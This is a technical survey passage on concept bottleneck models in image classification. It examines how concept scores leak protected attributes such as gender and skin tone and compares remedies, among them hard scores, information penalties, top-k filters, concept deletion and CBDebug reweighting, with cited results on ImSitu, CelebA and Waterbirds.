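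According to *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), earlier audits of medical images showed that the images reveal patients' demographics but did not test whether disease predictions use this information. The ImSitu experiment has the opposite gap because it measured the predictions but not the concept scores. Neither kind of study traces gender from the image through to a decision.

### CBMs trained on human concept labels

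The result may not carry over to a CBM trained on human concept labels. Tong and colleagues expect label-free models to leak more, because a language model's concepts tend to be less precise than an expert's and the CBM needs more of them to reach the same accuracy. For example, they consider "love" too abstract to see and suggest "arms embraced" instead. A CBM with 40 well-chosen concepts could not preserve a 512-number image vector in the way described above, but 40 scores are more than enough to encode a person's gender.

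There appears to be no published study that probes a CBM's scores for sex or race when annotators supplied the concept labels and the model's task was to predict something else. In the closest study, the CelebA experiment by Debole and colleagues, the model's task was to predict gender. The gap may be partly due to how researchers define leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task, and a protected attribute may be neither. He considers it legitimate to worry that models exploit unfair shortcuts, but regards this as a general problem of deep networks. The CBM and the direct classifier had similar figures on ImSitu, which is consistent with that view.

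Two fairness studies address related questions but do not test attribute leakage. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the hypothetical case of a hiring manager biased towards attractive applicants, and measures how strongly the concept "attractive" affects the decision in models trained on CelebA. But "attractive" is one of the named concepts, so anyone can see it in the bottleneck. In the SkinCon audit, the model's concept predictions depended on skin tone mainly because the dermatologists' labels did. The only sign of an additional effect was for hyperpigmentation, where the odds ratio between dark and light skin was 6.2 in the labels and 8.9 in the rounded predictions. Li and colleagues did not test whether that increase was statistically significant.

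*Attention IoU* (2025) examined classifiers trained on CelebA's human labels and found that their attention maps tied "blond hair" to "male" in a way that the correlation between the labels did not explain. "Wavy hair" did not show the same effect. A "blond hair" score could therefore depend on other signs of a person's gender. These classifiers were not CBMs, but a concept encoder learns the same attributes from the same kind of label. The study did not measure whether gender could be recovered from the scores, or how a label predictor would use that information.

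*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) reports the kind of probe that could detect leakage of a protected attribute, but it was run on bird photographs. The models were trained with 28 of the usual 112 concepts. A simple linear classifier then predicted the other 84 from the trained bottleneck, with an average accuracy of 94.3% for a concept embedding model and 91.8% for a model with unnamed extra numbers. Most of the attributes are absent from most birds, so always answering "absent" would also be right much of the time. The 28 known concepts also help to identify the species, and with it many of the other concepts. The paper presents the result as evidence that the bottleneck had learned useful features. If one of the withheld concepts had been a person's sex, an auditor would have treated the same result as a warning.

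*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests whether a concept embedding model's vectors reveal more about a bird's species than the model's visible concept scores do. A probe on the vectors was more accurate by 5 percentage points in one setting and 16 in another. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a similar problem with simple drawings of shapes, where an encoder trained on complete labels for shape and size can also reveal the shape's position. Both papers concern information that the concept names do not suggest, but neither involves people.

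An experimenter could use ImSitu to run the missing test. Its annotators recorded many of the objects and places in each photograph, and a CBM could use these records as human concept labels. The experimenter could then compare how well the labels and the scores predict gender, and check whether any extra information in the scores changes the predicted activity.

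## Can concept scores be made to carry less information?

Developers often have no record of the sex or race of the people in their training data. Several remedies for leakage don't need one, because they limit the information that concept scores can carry about the image as a whole or about the task label. Tong and colleagues tried a few of these remedies on their activity classifier and measured the effect on gender bias. The published results for the rest are on subjects such as birds, digits and hospital patients, and none cover a protected attribute, so their effect on sex or race has to be inferred from what each method rewards and penalizes.

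### Hard scores and independent training

The simplest remedy is to combine independent training with hard scores. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the encoder and the label predictor, training finds

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(c_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_i \log p_\phi(y_i \mid c_i)$$

This label predictor never received a soft score in training, so it can't have learned to infer a cook's sex from whether a score is 0.7 or 0.9.

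Havasi and colleagues don't round each score at 0.5, however. They treat the scores as probabilities, use them to draw many complete sets of present-or-absent values, and average the label predictor's answers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x)\, p_\phi(y \mid c)$$

Each set consists of hard values, but the average still depends on the soft scores. Suppose the encoder gives "stove" a score of 0.9 for a woman and 0.8 for a man, and the label predictor assigns "frying" a probability of 0.6 with a stove and 0.1 without one. The averages are 0.55 for the woman and 0.50 for the man. If the model predicts "frying" when the average is above 0.52, it does so for the woman but not for the man, even though both are at the same stove. Rounding the scores at 0.5 would prevent this but would discard the encoder's uncertainty. Even with rounding, the encoder may make different mistakes for men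 and women.

Havasi and colleagues compared several versions of the concept bottleneck model on hospital records and bird photographs. When measuring concept accuracy, they counted an example as correct only if the model predicted every concept correctly.

| Accuracy | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
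| Soft, independent training | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The plain hard model's label accuracy was lower than the jointly trained model's by 1.4 percentage points on the hospital records and 3.2 points on the birds. The bird comparison may favor the hard models because they had a two-layer label predictor, while the soft models had a linear one.

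The autoregressive encoder in the last row recovers most of the loss. An ordinary encoder draws each concept separately. If it gives "gas stove" and "electric stove" 0.5 each, half of the sets it draws will contain both or neither. An autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

$$p_\theta(c \mid x) = \prod_k p_\theta(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

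The design takes more computation. One pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds instead of 27. The design makes the concepts consistent with one another, but every step receives the image again, so it does not help prevent the encoder from using the cook's sex.

Park proposes a different way to model how concepts vary together, which sorts examples into hidden classes. This latent class model showed no leakage when Park retrained it on shuffled concept labels or gave it the correct concept values. Both tests measure only leakage about the task label, not about protected attributes.

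### Averaging rounded scores

Lockhart and colleagues wanted hard scores that still reflect uncertainty, so they used Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, and this method leaves it on when the model is in use, so each run of the encoder gives a slightly different answer. They rounded each answer to 0 or 1 and averaged the results. If the encoder detects a stove in 70 of 100 runs, the score is 0.7.

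| Label accuracy | Hard | Rounded, then averaged | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clouds of points, concept unrelated to label | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% |
| Overlapping clouds, uncertain concept indicates label | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| Odd or even digits, both concept digits missing | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% |

On the first and third tasks, where the concept labels carry no information about the answer, the averaged scores did no better than guessing. Averaging the soft outputs over the runs without rounding them first left 83.7% accuracy on the four clouds, so nearly all the leakage remained.

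The second task contains points whose concept value can't be determined from their position, and all of these points have the same task label. The encoder's outputs for these points vary from run to run, and this variation reveals the label. Lockhart and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of uncertainty, but under the definition $I(Y; \hat C \mid C)$ it is leakage, because the true concept labels don't contain the information.

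Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so an encoder's answers about erythema may vary more between runs for patients with dark skin. The score averaged over those runs would then reveal something about skin tone, a protected attribute, as a result of the method working as intended. Lockhart and colleagues tested the method only on generated points and handwritten digits.

### Giving missing information another path

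Hard scores cost the most accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues respond with a side channel: a set $z$ of unnamed yes-or-no values, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds, which the encoder predicts alongside the named concepts. Training maximizes

$$\sum_i \Big[ \log p_\theta(c_i \mid x_i) + \log \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x_i)\, p_\phi(y_i \mid c_i, z) \Big].$$

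When the experimenters withheld some concepts, this model predicted the label about as well as a jointly trained soft CBM. Correcting its named concepts also remained effective, although the first corrections helped slightly less on the bird dataset. According to the experimenters, the side channel holds information that would otherwise have leaked into the scores.

That helps the concept scores but may not keep the cook's sex out of the final prediction. In the earlier example with identical appliances, where the label is "frying" for 70% of the women and 40% of the men, training rewards the side channel for encoding the cook's sex, which takes only one of its 100 unnamed values.

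An audit of the concept scores alone could miss information that reaches the prediction by another route. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured concepts-task leakage, the extra information about the label in a predicted concept, for four designs. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and an energy-based CBM only 0.002. The energy-based model scored low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

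Havasi and colleagues' side channel has one safeguard that most others lack, which is that users can close it. A small extra network learns which values of $z$ usually accompany each set of concepts, and the model averages over those values without looking at the image:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p_\phi(y \mid c, z)$$

In the frying example, everyone would then get a probability of 55%. Predictions could no longer depend on a person's sex through $z$, but the model would also lose the accuracy that the side channel provided.

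A decision tree can limit where the label predictor uses soft scores. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use the trees from their leakage measure as the label predictor. The main tree uses hard scores, and they add a second tree with soft scores only at leaves where it can separate the task labels further. They first calibrate the soft scores, so that a score of 0.7 means the concept is present about 70% of the time. On a small digit dataset, only three of 15 leaves gained a second tree.

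| Label accuracy | Digits | Birds (45 concepts) | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores only | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Soft scores in some leaves | 49.6% | 47.4% | 82.1% |
| Soft scores throughout | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Standard network | 99.99% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The drawback is clearest on the bird data, where confining the soft scores to a few leaves lost most of the nine points they could have added.

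The trees help with fairness because a person can see where leaked information enters. One of the bird trees separates two kinds of woodpecker by whether the score for "solid breast pattern" exceeds 0.7. If a tree for activities split a leaf at a "stove" score of 0.85, an auditor could count the men and women on each side. But the second trees appear where the named concepts fail to predict the label, which is also where sex is most useful to the model. Ragkousis and Parbhoo did not examine any protected attribute, although one of their tasks was to predict which intensive-care patients would die.

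### Penalizing information about the image

Training can also penalize surplus information directly. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, start from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what predicts the label and discard the rest of the input. Leaving out a constant, one of their two versions minimizes

$$L_Y + L_C + \beta\, I(X; \hat C),$$

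which is joint training with a charge of $\beta$ for every bit the scores carry about the image. Since the scores can only learn about a person from the image, $I(\hat C; A) \le I(X; \hat C)$, and a strong enough penalty would remove the protected attribute along with everything else.

The difficulty is that the charge applies equally to wanted and unwanted information:

$$I(X; \hat C) = I(C; \hat C) + I(X; \hat C \mid C)$$

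The first term on the right is the information the scores carry about the concept labels, and the second is all the information they carry beyond that. The penalty treats both terms alike. The concept loss pushes the model to keep the first, while the task loss pushes it to keep any information that helps predict the task label, including information about sex.

Whether the concept scores still encode sex depends on how much it helps predict the label. In the frying example, the penalty for encoding sex completely is $\beta$ times 1 bit, and doing so lowers the best possible task loss by 0.067 bits. Galliamov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so encoding sex would raise the total loss. If the label were "frying" for 95% of the women and 5% of the men, encoding sex would lower the task loss by 0.71 bits, and the total loss would fall. In theory, then, this penalty removes only weak associations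 with a protected attribute.

Galliamov and colleagues added the penalty to six kinds of CBM. For a soft, jointly trained model, accuracy on the birds rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and on a varied collection of object photographs from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On animal photographs, the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. Leakage, measured by how much the scores for some concepts reveal about others, fell. On the birds, the measure for individual concepts dropped from 4.7 to 2.0 and the one for the whole set from 66 to 62. For independently trained hard models, both measures hardly changed.

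The penalty appears to remedy leakage without reducing accuracy, but another finding complicates the explanation. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information about the image each model retained, expecting the penalty to reduce it. The penalty did so for an improved concept embedding model, but ordinary CBMs retained less information without it. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress indiscriminately and lose useful features, while the penalty leads to a representation that keeps "all the signal that drives Y". They also tried six values of $\beta$, but the results were inconclusive.

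These results are discouraging for anyone trying to prevent attribute leakage, because the theoretical protection comes from lowering $I(X; \hat C)$, which did not happen in the most common type of model. A representation that keeps every signal relevant to the label will also keep sex if sex helps predict the label.

### Penalizing everything beyond the concept

Almudévar and colleagues, who argued in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss leaves surplus information alone, propose to penalize only that surplus:

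$$L_Y + L_C + \gamma \sum_j I(\hat C_j; X \mid C_j)$$

The goal is minimality, meaning that each score should contain nothing about the image except the value of its own concept. Any extra information in a score is hard to compute, so training minimizes an upper bound on it. The model adds a little random noise to each score and learns one target for "present" and one for "absent". If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty for one score is its squared distance from the target for the concept's true value, divided by $2\sigma^2$.

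This penalty would remove the hidden code in the stove and oven example. There, a visible stove scored 0.9 and a visible oven 0.7 if the person was a man, and the scores were swapped for a woman. If the target for "present" is 0.8, all four scores are penalized, and the penalty disappears only when every score is 0.8 for both men and women.

The argument holds in general. If the noise in each score is independent of the others,

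$$I(\hat C; A \mid C) \le I(\hat C; X \mid C) \le \sum_j I(\hat C_j; X \mid C_j).$$

The left-hand side is attribute leakage, and the right-hand side is what the method penalizes. Driving the penalty to zero therefore removes leakage of sex, race and age, whether or not they predict the task label, and these attributes don't need to be recorded. None of the other objectives has this guarantee.

In practice the penalty won't reach zero, because some images are ambiguous. When a photograph is equally likely to be labeled "erythema present" or "erythema absent", a score halfway between the two targets minimizes the expected squared distance. Scores will therefore fall between the targets more often for patients whose skin makes redness hard to see. The guarantee also doesn't limit $I(C; A)$. Neckties remain a proxy for being male, and an encoder that copies dermatologists' labels will also copy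 the labels' dependence on skin tone.

The loss in accuracy depends on how complete the concept list is. In the frying example, full minimality would lower the best possible accuracy from 65% to 55%. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models retained less irrelevant information than the other designs they compared, but the irrelevant factors they measured, such as an object's position, did not include any property of a person.

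### Penalizing information about the label

Two other methods go after task leakage alone. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, classify news articles from their text and pictures together. They turn the concepts-task leakage score into a training loss, which for each concept is

$$L_{\text{leak}} = \left[ \frac{I(\hat C_j; Y) - I(C_j; Y)}{H(Y)} \right]^2.$$

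Because the difference is squared, training also penalizes a score that carries less information about the label than the true concept does. To let training adjust the estimated information, Moreau and colleagues smooth the observed scores into continuous distributions, one for all examples and one for each task label. They also replace the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept, because a predictor that is too simple encourages leakage. They report a drastic reduction in leakage, with accuracy that matches that of a fine-tuned network without a bottleneck.

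This loss leaves a protected attribute several ways through:

- If sex doesn't help to predict the label, a score can reveal it completely without any penalty.
- If sex does help, a score can trade one kind of information for another. When the "stove" label carries 0.20 bits about the task, a score with 0.15 bits from the stove and 0.05 bits from the cook's sex has the right total.
- Because the loss examines one concept at a time, it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals.

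*Tackling Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a short project write-up, uses a competing classifier in place of an estimate of information. This critic, with weights $\psi$, receives the same scores as the label predictor and also tries to predict the task label. The encoder tries to make it fail:

$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \max_{\psi}\; L_Y + \lambda_c L_C - \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{critic}}$$

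Training starts without the critic and adds it late. According to the write-up, this brings concepts-task leakage close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive with ordinary CBMs. The write-up gives no figures, and there appears to be no paper with the full experiments.

There is reason to doubt that the critic does what its name suggests. It has the same structure, the same inputs and the same loss as the label predictor. If both learn as well as they can, their losses are equal, and the encoder is left to minimize

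$$(1 - \lambda_{\text{adv}})\, L_Y + \lambda_c L_C.$$

That is ordinary joint training with less weight on the task. Parisini and colleagues found that shifting weight towards the concept loss reduces task leakage but doesn't eliminate it. At $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$ the task loss drops out and the encoder learns from the concept labels alone, as in sequential training, which still leaks. A critic that is temporarily better or worse than the label predictor could have a further effect during training, but the write-up gives no way to judge how large. This critic predicts $Y$, and an adversary that predicts the protected attribute is a different method that needs records of that attribute.

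### Does less task leakage mean less attribute leakage?

Low task leakage does not necessarily mean low attribute leakage. In the frying example, scores that reveal sex perfectly have an attribute leakage of 1 bit, the maximum, but a task leakage of only 0.067 bits, or about 7% of the total uncertainty about the label. *Measuring What Matters* reports an average of about 5% per concept for an ordinary CBM, so 7% would not alarm anyone who looked only at task leakage. If men and women were frying equally often, the task leakage would be zero, but the scores could still identify everyone's sex.

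Removing task leakage completely would also remove attribute leakage if sex is the only extra information in the scores and it predicts the label once the concepts are known. In that case, the scores can't carry information about sex without also carrying information about the label. If the scores contain other extra information, its effect on the label can cancel the effect of sex, so attribute leakage can remain even without task leakage.

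The table applies this reasoning to each method, assuming that training fully achieves what the objective asks for.

| Method | What it restricts | If sex helps predict the label | If sex does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores, rounded at 0.5 | Differences within "present" and within "absent" | Removed, except through mistakes | Removed, except through mistakes |
| Galliamov and colleagues' penalty | All information about the image | Kept if useful enough | Removed |
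| Almudévar and colleagues' penalty | Information beyond each score's own concept | Removed | Removed |
| Moreau and colleagues' penalty | Extra information about the label in each score | Reduced, with gaps | Not restricted |
| Adversarial critic | Information about the label in all scores together | Possibly reduced | Not restricted |

The last column matters less for decisions, since a label predictor is unlikely to learn to use sex when sex doesn't improve its predictions. It still matters in close cases, where a small shift in a score can change the outcome, and when someone trains another model on the same scores for a different task.

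### Using fewer scores

The remaining methods leave the encoder unchanged and limit how many of its scores can influence a prediction. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a tree of small decisions, each of which uses a few concepts of its own. The paper includes a proposition that, if an image vector has $d$ numbers, an ordinary CBM needs on the order of $d$ random, meaningless concepts to keep the classes separable, while a tree with $m$ decisions needs on the order of $m \times d$. The tree therefore makes it harder to leak the whole image vector. But the result is about separating all the classes at once, whereas sex is a single distinction, and two scores were enough to convey it in the stove-and-oven example.

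*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models in which the designer restricts which concepts can influence one another and which can influence each label. The paper's hypothesis is that blocking senseless connections reduces task leakage. For example, the designer could stop "clay" from contributing to "frying". But the connection from "stove" to "frying" would have to stay, so anything the "stove" score reveals about the cook could still influence the prediction.

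Tong and colleagues tried three restrictions of this general kind on ImSitu, and these are the only attribute-blind remedies here with results for a protected attribute. To test the first, sparsity, they trained 15 models, combining five strengths of the penalty on the label predictor's weights with three cutoffs for discarding concepts that match no photograph well. Sparser models generally amplified gender bias less but were less accurate. A model with an average of 804 concepts per activity was almost as accurate as the direct classifier on CLIP features, but accuracy fell to about 12% with an average of 31.

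A short list of concepts doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model kept 25 to 35 concepts per class and was right 72% of the time. Part of the problem on ImSitu may be that the penalty deletes some weights and also shrinks the rest. CLIP's scores there varied only between about 0.1 and 0.25, so the label predictor needed large weights to tell similar activities apart.

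The alternative is a top-$k$ filter, which keeps the $k$ highest concept scores for each photograph and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity uses the same list of concepts for an activity in every photograph, while the filter selects concepts for each photograph separately, so a picture of frying outdoors can draw on different concepts from one of frying in a kitchen. With $k = 30$, the model reached 37.5% accuracy, three times that of the sparse model with about the same number of concepts.

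| Classifier | Accuracy | Bias amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier on CLIP features | 44.10% | 8.68 |
| CBM with sparsity | 41.51% | 8.19 |
| CBM with top-$k$ filter | 43.35% | 7.84 |

The filtered CBM was better than the sparse one in both respects, and it came within a percentage point of the direct classifier's accuracy. Tong and colleagues don't state which $k$ this model used. Its accuracy is well above the 37.5% at $k = 30$, so it probably kept many more scores than a person would want to read.

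The filter improves fairness only slightly. Bias amplification was 0.35 points lower than with sparsity and 0.84 points lower than with the direct classifier, again as averages over five runs without error bars. By the same rough calculation as before, someone could guess gender correctly from the predictions about 62.8% of the time with the filter and 63.0% with sparsity. About nine tenths of the direct classifier's bias amplification remained, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't eliminate leakage.

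One reason may be that the choice of which concepts to keep is itself informative. There are about $2^{190}$ ways to choose 30 concepts out of 1,000, so even if the filter replaced every surviving score with a 1, the choice could in principle carry up to 190 bits. A photograph of a man is also more likely to have "a necktie" among its highest scores, and a filter that keeps the strongest concepts will keep accurate proxies.

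Quantization, the third restriction, makes the remaining scores coarser. To stop the label predictor from learning patterns in tiny differences, Tong and colleagues grouped the scores above the average into steps of half a standard deviation and treated all scores within a step as equal. If the standard deviation is 0.04, each step is 0.02 wide, and scores of 0.171 and 0.188 could become the same number. With a low $k$, the effect was insignificant. With more concepts per photograph, quantization made the model somewhat fairer and reduced accuracy very little, though Tong and colleagues give no figures.

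The benefit plausibly appeared only with many concepts because small contributions add up across them. But rounding to coarse steps also hides small differences less well when there are hundreds of scores. Suppose each score is 0.005 higher for women and scores are spread evenly within steps of 0.02. The shift moves a quarter of the scores up by a whole step and leaves the others unchanged, so the average difference between women and men is still 0.005. A label predictor that adds up hundreds of such scores can recover much of what the rounding removed from each one.

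## Does removing or overriding suspect concepts help?

Rounding and filtering treat every concept alike. Because a CBM's concepts have names, developers can also look for the ones connected with a protected attribute, then delete them or overwrite their scores. Tong and colleagues tried both on their activity classifier and reduced its gender bias by at most half a percentage point.

### Two lists of suspects

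For the first list, Tong and colleagues took the concepts with the largest weights in the version of their CBM that predicts gender. They discuss these examples from the top ten for each gender:

| | Linked to men | Linked to women |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | "a necktie", "a tie rack" | "a blouse", "a pointed top" |
| Useful for some activities | "a football" | "a nurse", "a receptionist desk", "a blow dryer" |
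| Other objects | "clay", "a mat" | "a goal", "a dolly" |

The clothing is an obvious proxy, and Tong and colleagues say it should be removed. "A football" is a harder case because removing it might make the model fairer, but a football is also good evidence that someone is kicking.

"Clay" and "a mat" are more surprising. Both may appear more often with men in ImSitu, but a concept can also rank high when the object has nothing to do with gender, because its weight in the gender classifier depends on what its score adds to the other scores. For instance, a linear gender classifier would give large weights of opposite sign to the earlier "stove" and "oven" scores, because the difference between them reveals the cook's sex. The ranking therefore mixes proxies for gender with leaky scores.

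For the second list, Tong and colleagues used a language model to rate how strongly each concept is associated with gender, and took the 46 highest. This is much quicker than reading 1,976 concepts by hand, and it needs no record of anyone's gender. But the ratings are based only on the concepts' wording, so they can identify "a necktie" as gendered but can't show that the score for "clay" helps to predict gender in these photographs.

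### Deletion with and without retraining

Tong and colleagues deleted the suspect concepts and retrained the label predictor. To their surprise, the new model was no fairer than the old one, though they give no figures. They hypothesize that the retrained weights "leak gender information in a different way".

They then reused the old label predictor and set the suspect concepts' scores to zero at test time. Zeroing the top 50 concepts from the gender classifier lowered bias amplification by 0.5 percentage points, and zeroing the 46 from the language model lowered it by 0.3 points. Accuracy fell by about 0.6%. If the baseline was the sparse CBM, whose bias amplification was 8.19 points, zeroing the gender classifier's list removed about 6% of it. The top-$k$ filter reduced bias amplification by nearly as much and raised accuracy.

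These differences are close to the sampling error expected from this dataset, and Tong and colleagues report no error bars, so the contrast between "no improvement" and an improvement of 0.3 to 0.5 points may be partly chance. It is much clearer that most of the bias remained either way.

Zero is also an odd replacement value, because CLIP gives even absent concepts a score well above zero. Setting the score for "a necktie" to zero therefore shifts the totals for some activities in nearly every photograph, whoever is in it, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Replacing the score with its average would avoid this.

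A control that deletes random concepts would help too, because deleting any 50 concepts changes a model. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which presents a method for finding biased concepts in an ordinary trained network, includes such a control in a test on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the answer. Suppressing the colour-related concepts did less damage than suppressing random ones, which suggests that the method had found the right concepts. Even so, accuracy did not improve for the group on which the network did worst. A plausible explanation is that colour and shape were so entangled in the network that removing one also removed part of the other. This experiment involved no protected attribute, but a "blouse" score could be entangled with useful information in the same way.

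A related problem arises when a user overrides one suspicious score in a single photograph, because several scores can contain leaked information. The earlier label predictor, with weights of 2.5 on "oven" and −2.5 on "stove" and a constant of 0.5, outputs 0 for a man and 1 for a woman when both appliances are present. If a user corrects only "stove" to its true value of 1, the outputs become −0.25 and 0.25, so half the difference remains. Correcting both scores gives 0.5 for everyone. Partial corrections can also make predictions less accurate. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this effect intervention harm and defines it as the rise in expected task loss when a user corrects some concepts and leaves the others as predicted.

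### How retraining can restore what deletion removed

In a CBM that takes its scores from CLIP, a deleted score may be recoverable exactly. Take the earlier image vector $(u, v)$ and the two concepts with scores $s_1 = u$ and $s_2 = 0.6u + 0.8v$, and let "a necktie" have the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its score is then

$$s_{\text{necktie}} = 0.8u + 0.6v = 0.35\,s_1 + 0.75\,s_2.$$

Suppose the score for "a necktie" always equals 0.35 times the score for one concept plus 0.75 times the score for another. If the old label predictor gave "a necktie" a weight of 2, a new predictor without that concept can make identical predictions for every photograph by adding 0.7 to the weight of the first concept and 1.5 to the weight of the second.

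The ImSitu model has the same redundancy on a larger scale. Deleting 46 or 50 concepts leaves at least 950, probably enough to reconstruct any deleted score. The reconstruction would incur a larger weight penalty, since it may need hundreds of small weights in place of one large one, so the retrained model would probably only approximate the old one.

Retraining also uses the same photographs and activity labels. If a person's gender helped to predict the activity before, it still does, and nothing in the training objective discourages the model from using it. In a jointly trained CBM, the encoder could also adapt by putting the missing information into the remaining scores.

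A simpler explanation for the ImSitu result is that the deleted concepts contributed little to the bias. Zeroing them removed at most half a point of bias, so retraining had little to restore. Tong and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations by measuring how well the remaining scores predict gender, but they did not report this. They conclude that a concept's meaning matters less for fairness than they had expected. They advise against removing concepts when the protected attribute is recorded, because training directly against that attribute worked better.

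### Reweighting the training data

If retraining on the same data restores the problem, one response is to change the data. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) proposes CBDebug, which does this. A person first marks the concepts that the model should not use, such as "beach" and "forest" in a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds. The method then has four steps.

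1. **Label.** The model's own encoder scores every training image on the marked concepts. These scores, $v_i$ for image $i$, serve as a record of how strongly the unwanted feature is present, so nobody has to annotate the images.

2. **Reweight.** The method makes a second copy of the data in which the task labels $y$ are shuffled at random, which breaks any link between $v$ and $y$. A classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If $\eta(y_i, v_i)$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the shuffled copy, image $i$ gets the weight

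$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}.$$

3. **Augment.** Images with low weights are the ones that fit the unwanted pattern. The method alters many of these by blending in a picture of a marked concept, such as bamboo behind a waterbird, and leaves the task label as it was.

4. **Retrain.** The model trains again on the altered images, with each image counting in proportion to its weight.

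The second step is called permutation weighting, and a short calculation shows why it works. If the two copies are equally large, the best possible classifier outputs $\eta = p(y)p(v) / [p(y)p(v) + p(y,v)]$. The weight is then $u = p(y)p(v)/p(y,v)$, and multiplying the real distribution by it gives

$$p(y,v)\,u = p(y)\,p(v).$$

In the weighted data, the marked concepts and the task label are independent.

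A real classifier only partly achieves this. Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The table compares the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's marks with the weights that would make bird and background fully independent. The second set is calculated from the counts.

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
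|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Average weight | 1.1 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight needed for independence | 0.8 | 5.2 | 14.7 | 0.3 |

Before weighting, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds were on water. With the average weights, the figures become about 61% and 12%. The link between bird type and background is much weaker but remains, perhaps because scores for "beach" and similar concepts measure the background imperfectly.

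Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the unwanted feature is whether the scene is indoors. In ISIC, the task is to recognize malignant skin lesions, and the unwanted features are artefacts such as rulers and ink marks. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the unwanted feature is gender. Only CelebA involves a protected attribute.

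The results below are for a CBM that takes its concept scores from image-text models such as CLIP. A language model chooses which concepts to mark. The main measure is AUC for ISIC and accuracy on the worst group for three other datasets. A group is a combination of task label and unwanted feature, such as blond men.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | ISIC, AUC |
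|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 76.2% | 39.3% |
| Marked concepts removed | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 19.9% | 41.7% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 79.9% | 37.7% |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 73.9% | 52.6% |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 68.7% | 58.0% |

Removal alone cut average accuracy on CelebA from 76.2% to 19.9%, whereas zeroing 50 concepts on ImSitu had lowered accuracy by only about 0.6%. The difference probably comes from the number of concepts in use. Enouen and Galhotra's models of this type relied on roughly 10 to 30 concepts, so losing a few left the label predictor with little information.

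Ordinary retraining more than repaired this, raising average accuracy on CelebA to 79.9% and worst-group accuracy to 22.2%, both higher than in the original model. But retraining can bring in new proxies. On Waterbirds, the retrained model gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo" in place of the background concepts that had been marked. A reader of the new list could spot those two and mark them in a second round. The replacements on CelebA are harder to judge. The original model had associated "male face" with dark hair and "female face" with blond hair. After ordinary retraining, the top concepts for dark hair included "building", "counter" and "ceiling", and after CBDebug they included "granite" and "mirror". None of these has an obvious connection with gender or hair. "Less visible roots" and "more visible roots" were both among the top concepts for blond hair in every version, so at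 least one of those scores must reflect something other than what its name describes.

CBDebug did much better than ordinary retraining for the worst group on CelebA, raising its accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%. This is probably the best published evidence that marking concepts can reduce a gender-related error in a CBM. But with two possible answers, 51.3% is about what guessing would achieve, and average accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Reweighting without augmentation gave better worst-group and average accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra don't report how well someone could guess gender from the predictions, or the accuracy of each group separately, which readers would need to check equalized odds.

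The method also worked with human judgement. When six computer science students marked the concepts, worst-group accuracy of the same type of model rose from 25.8% to 51.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 89.3% on MetaShift. A second type of model, which uses image patches instead of words as concepts, improved from 71.9% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 57.3% on MetaShift. For the text-based models, two students marking the same model agreed on only about half of their choices. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the text-based model on Waterbirds.

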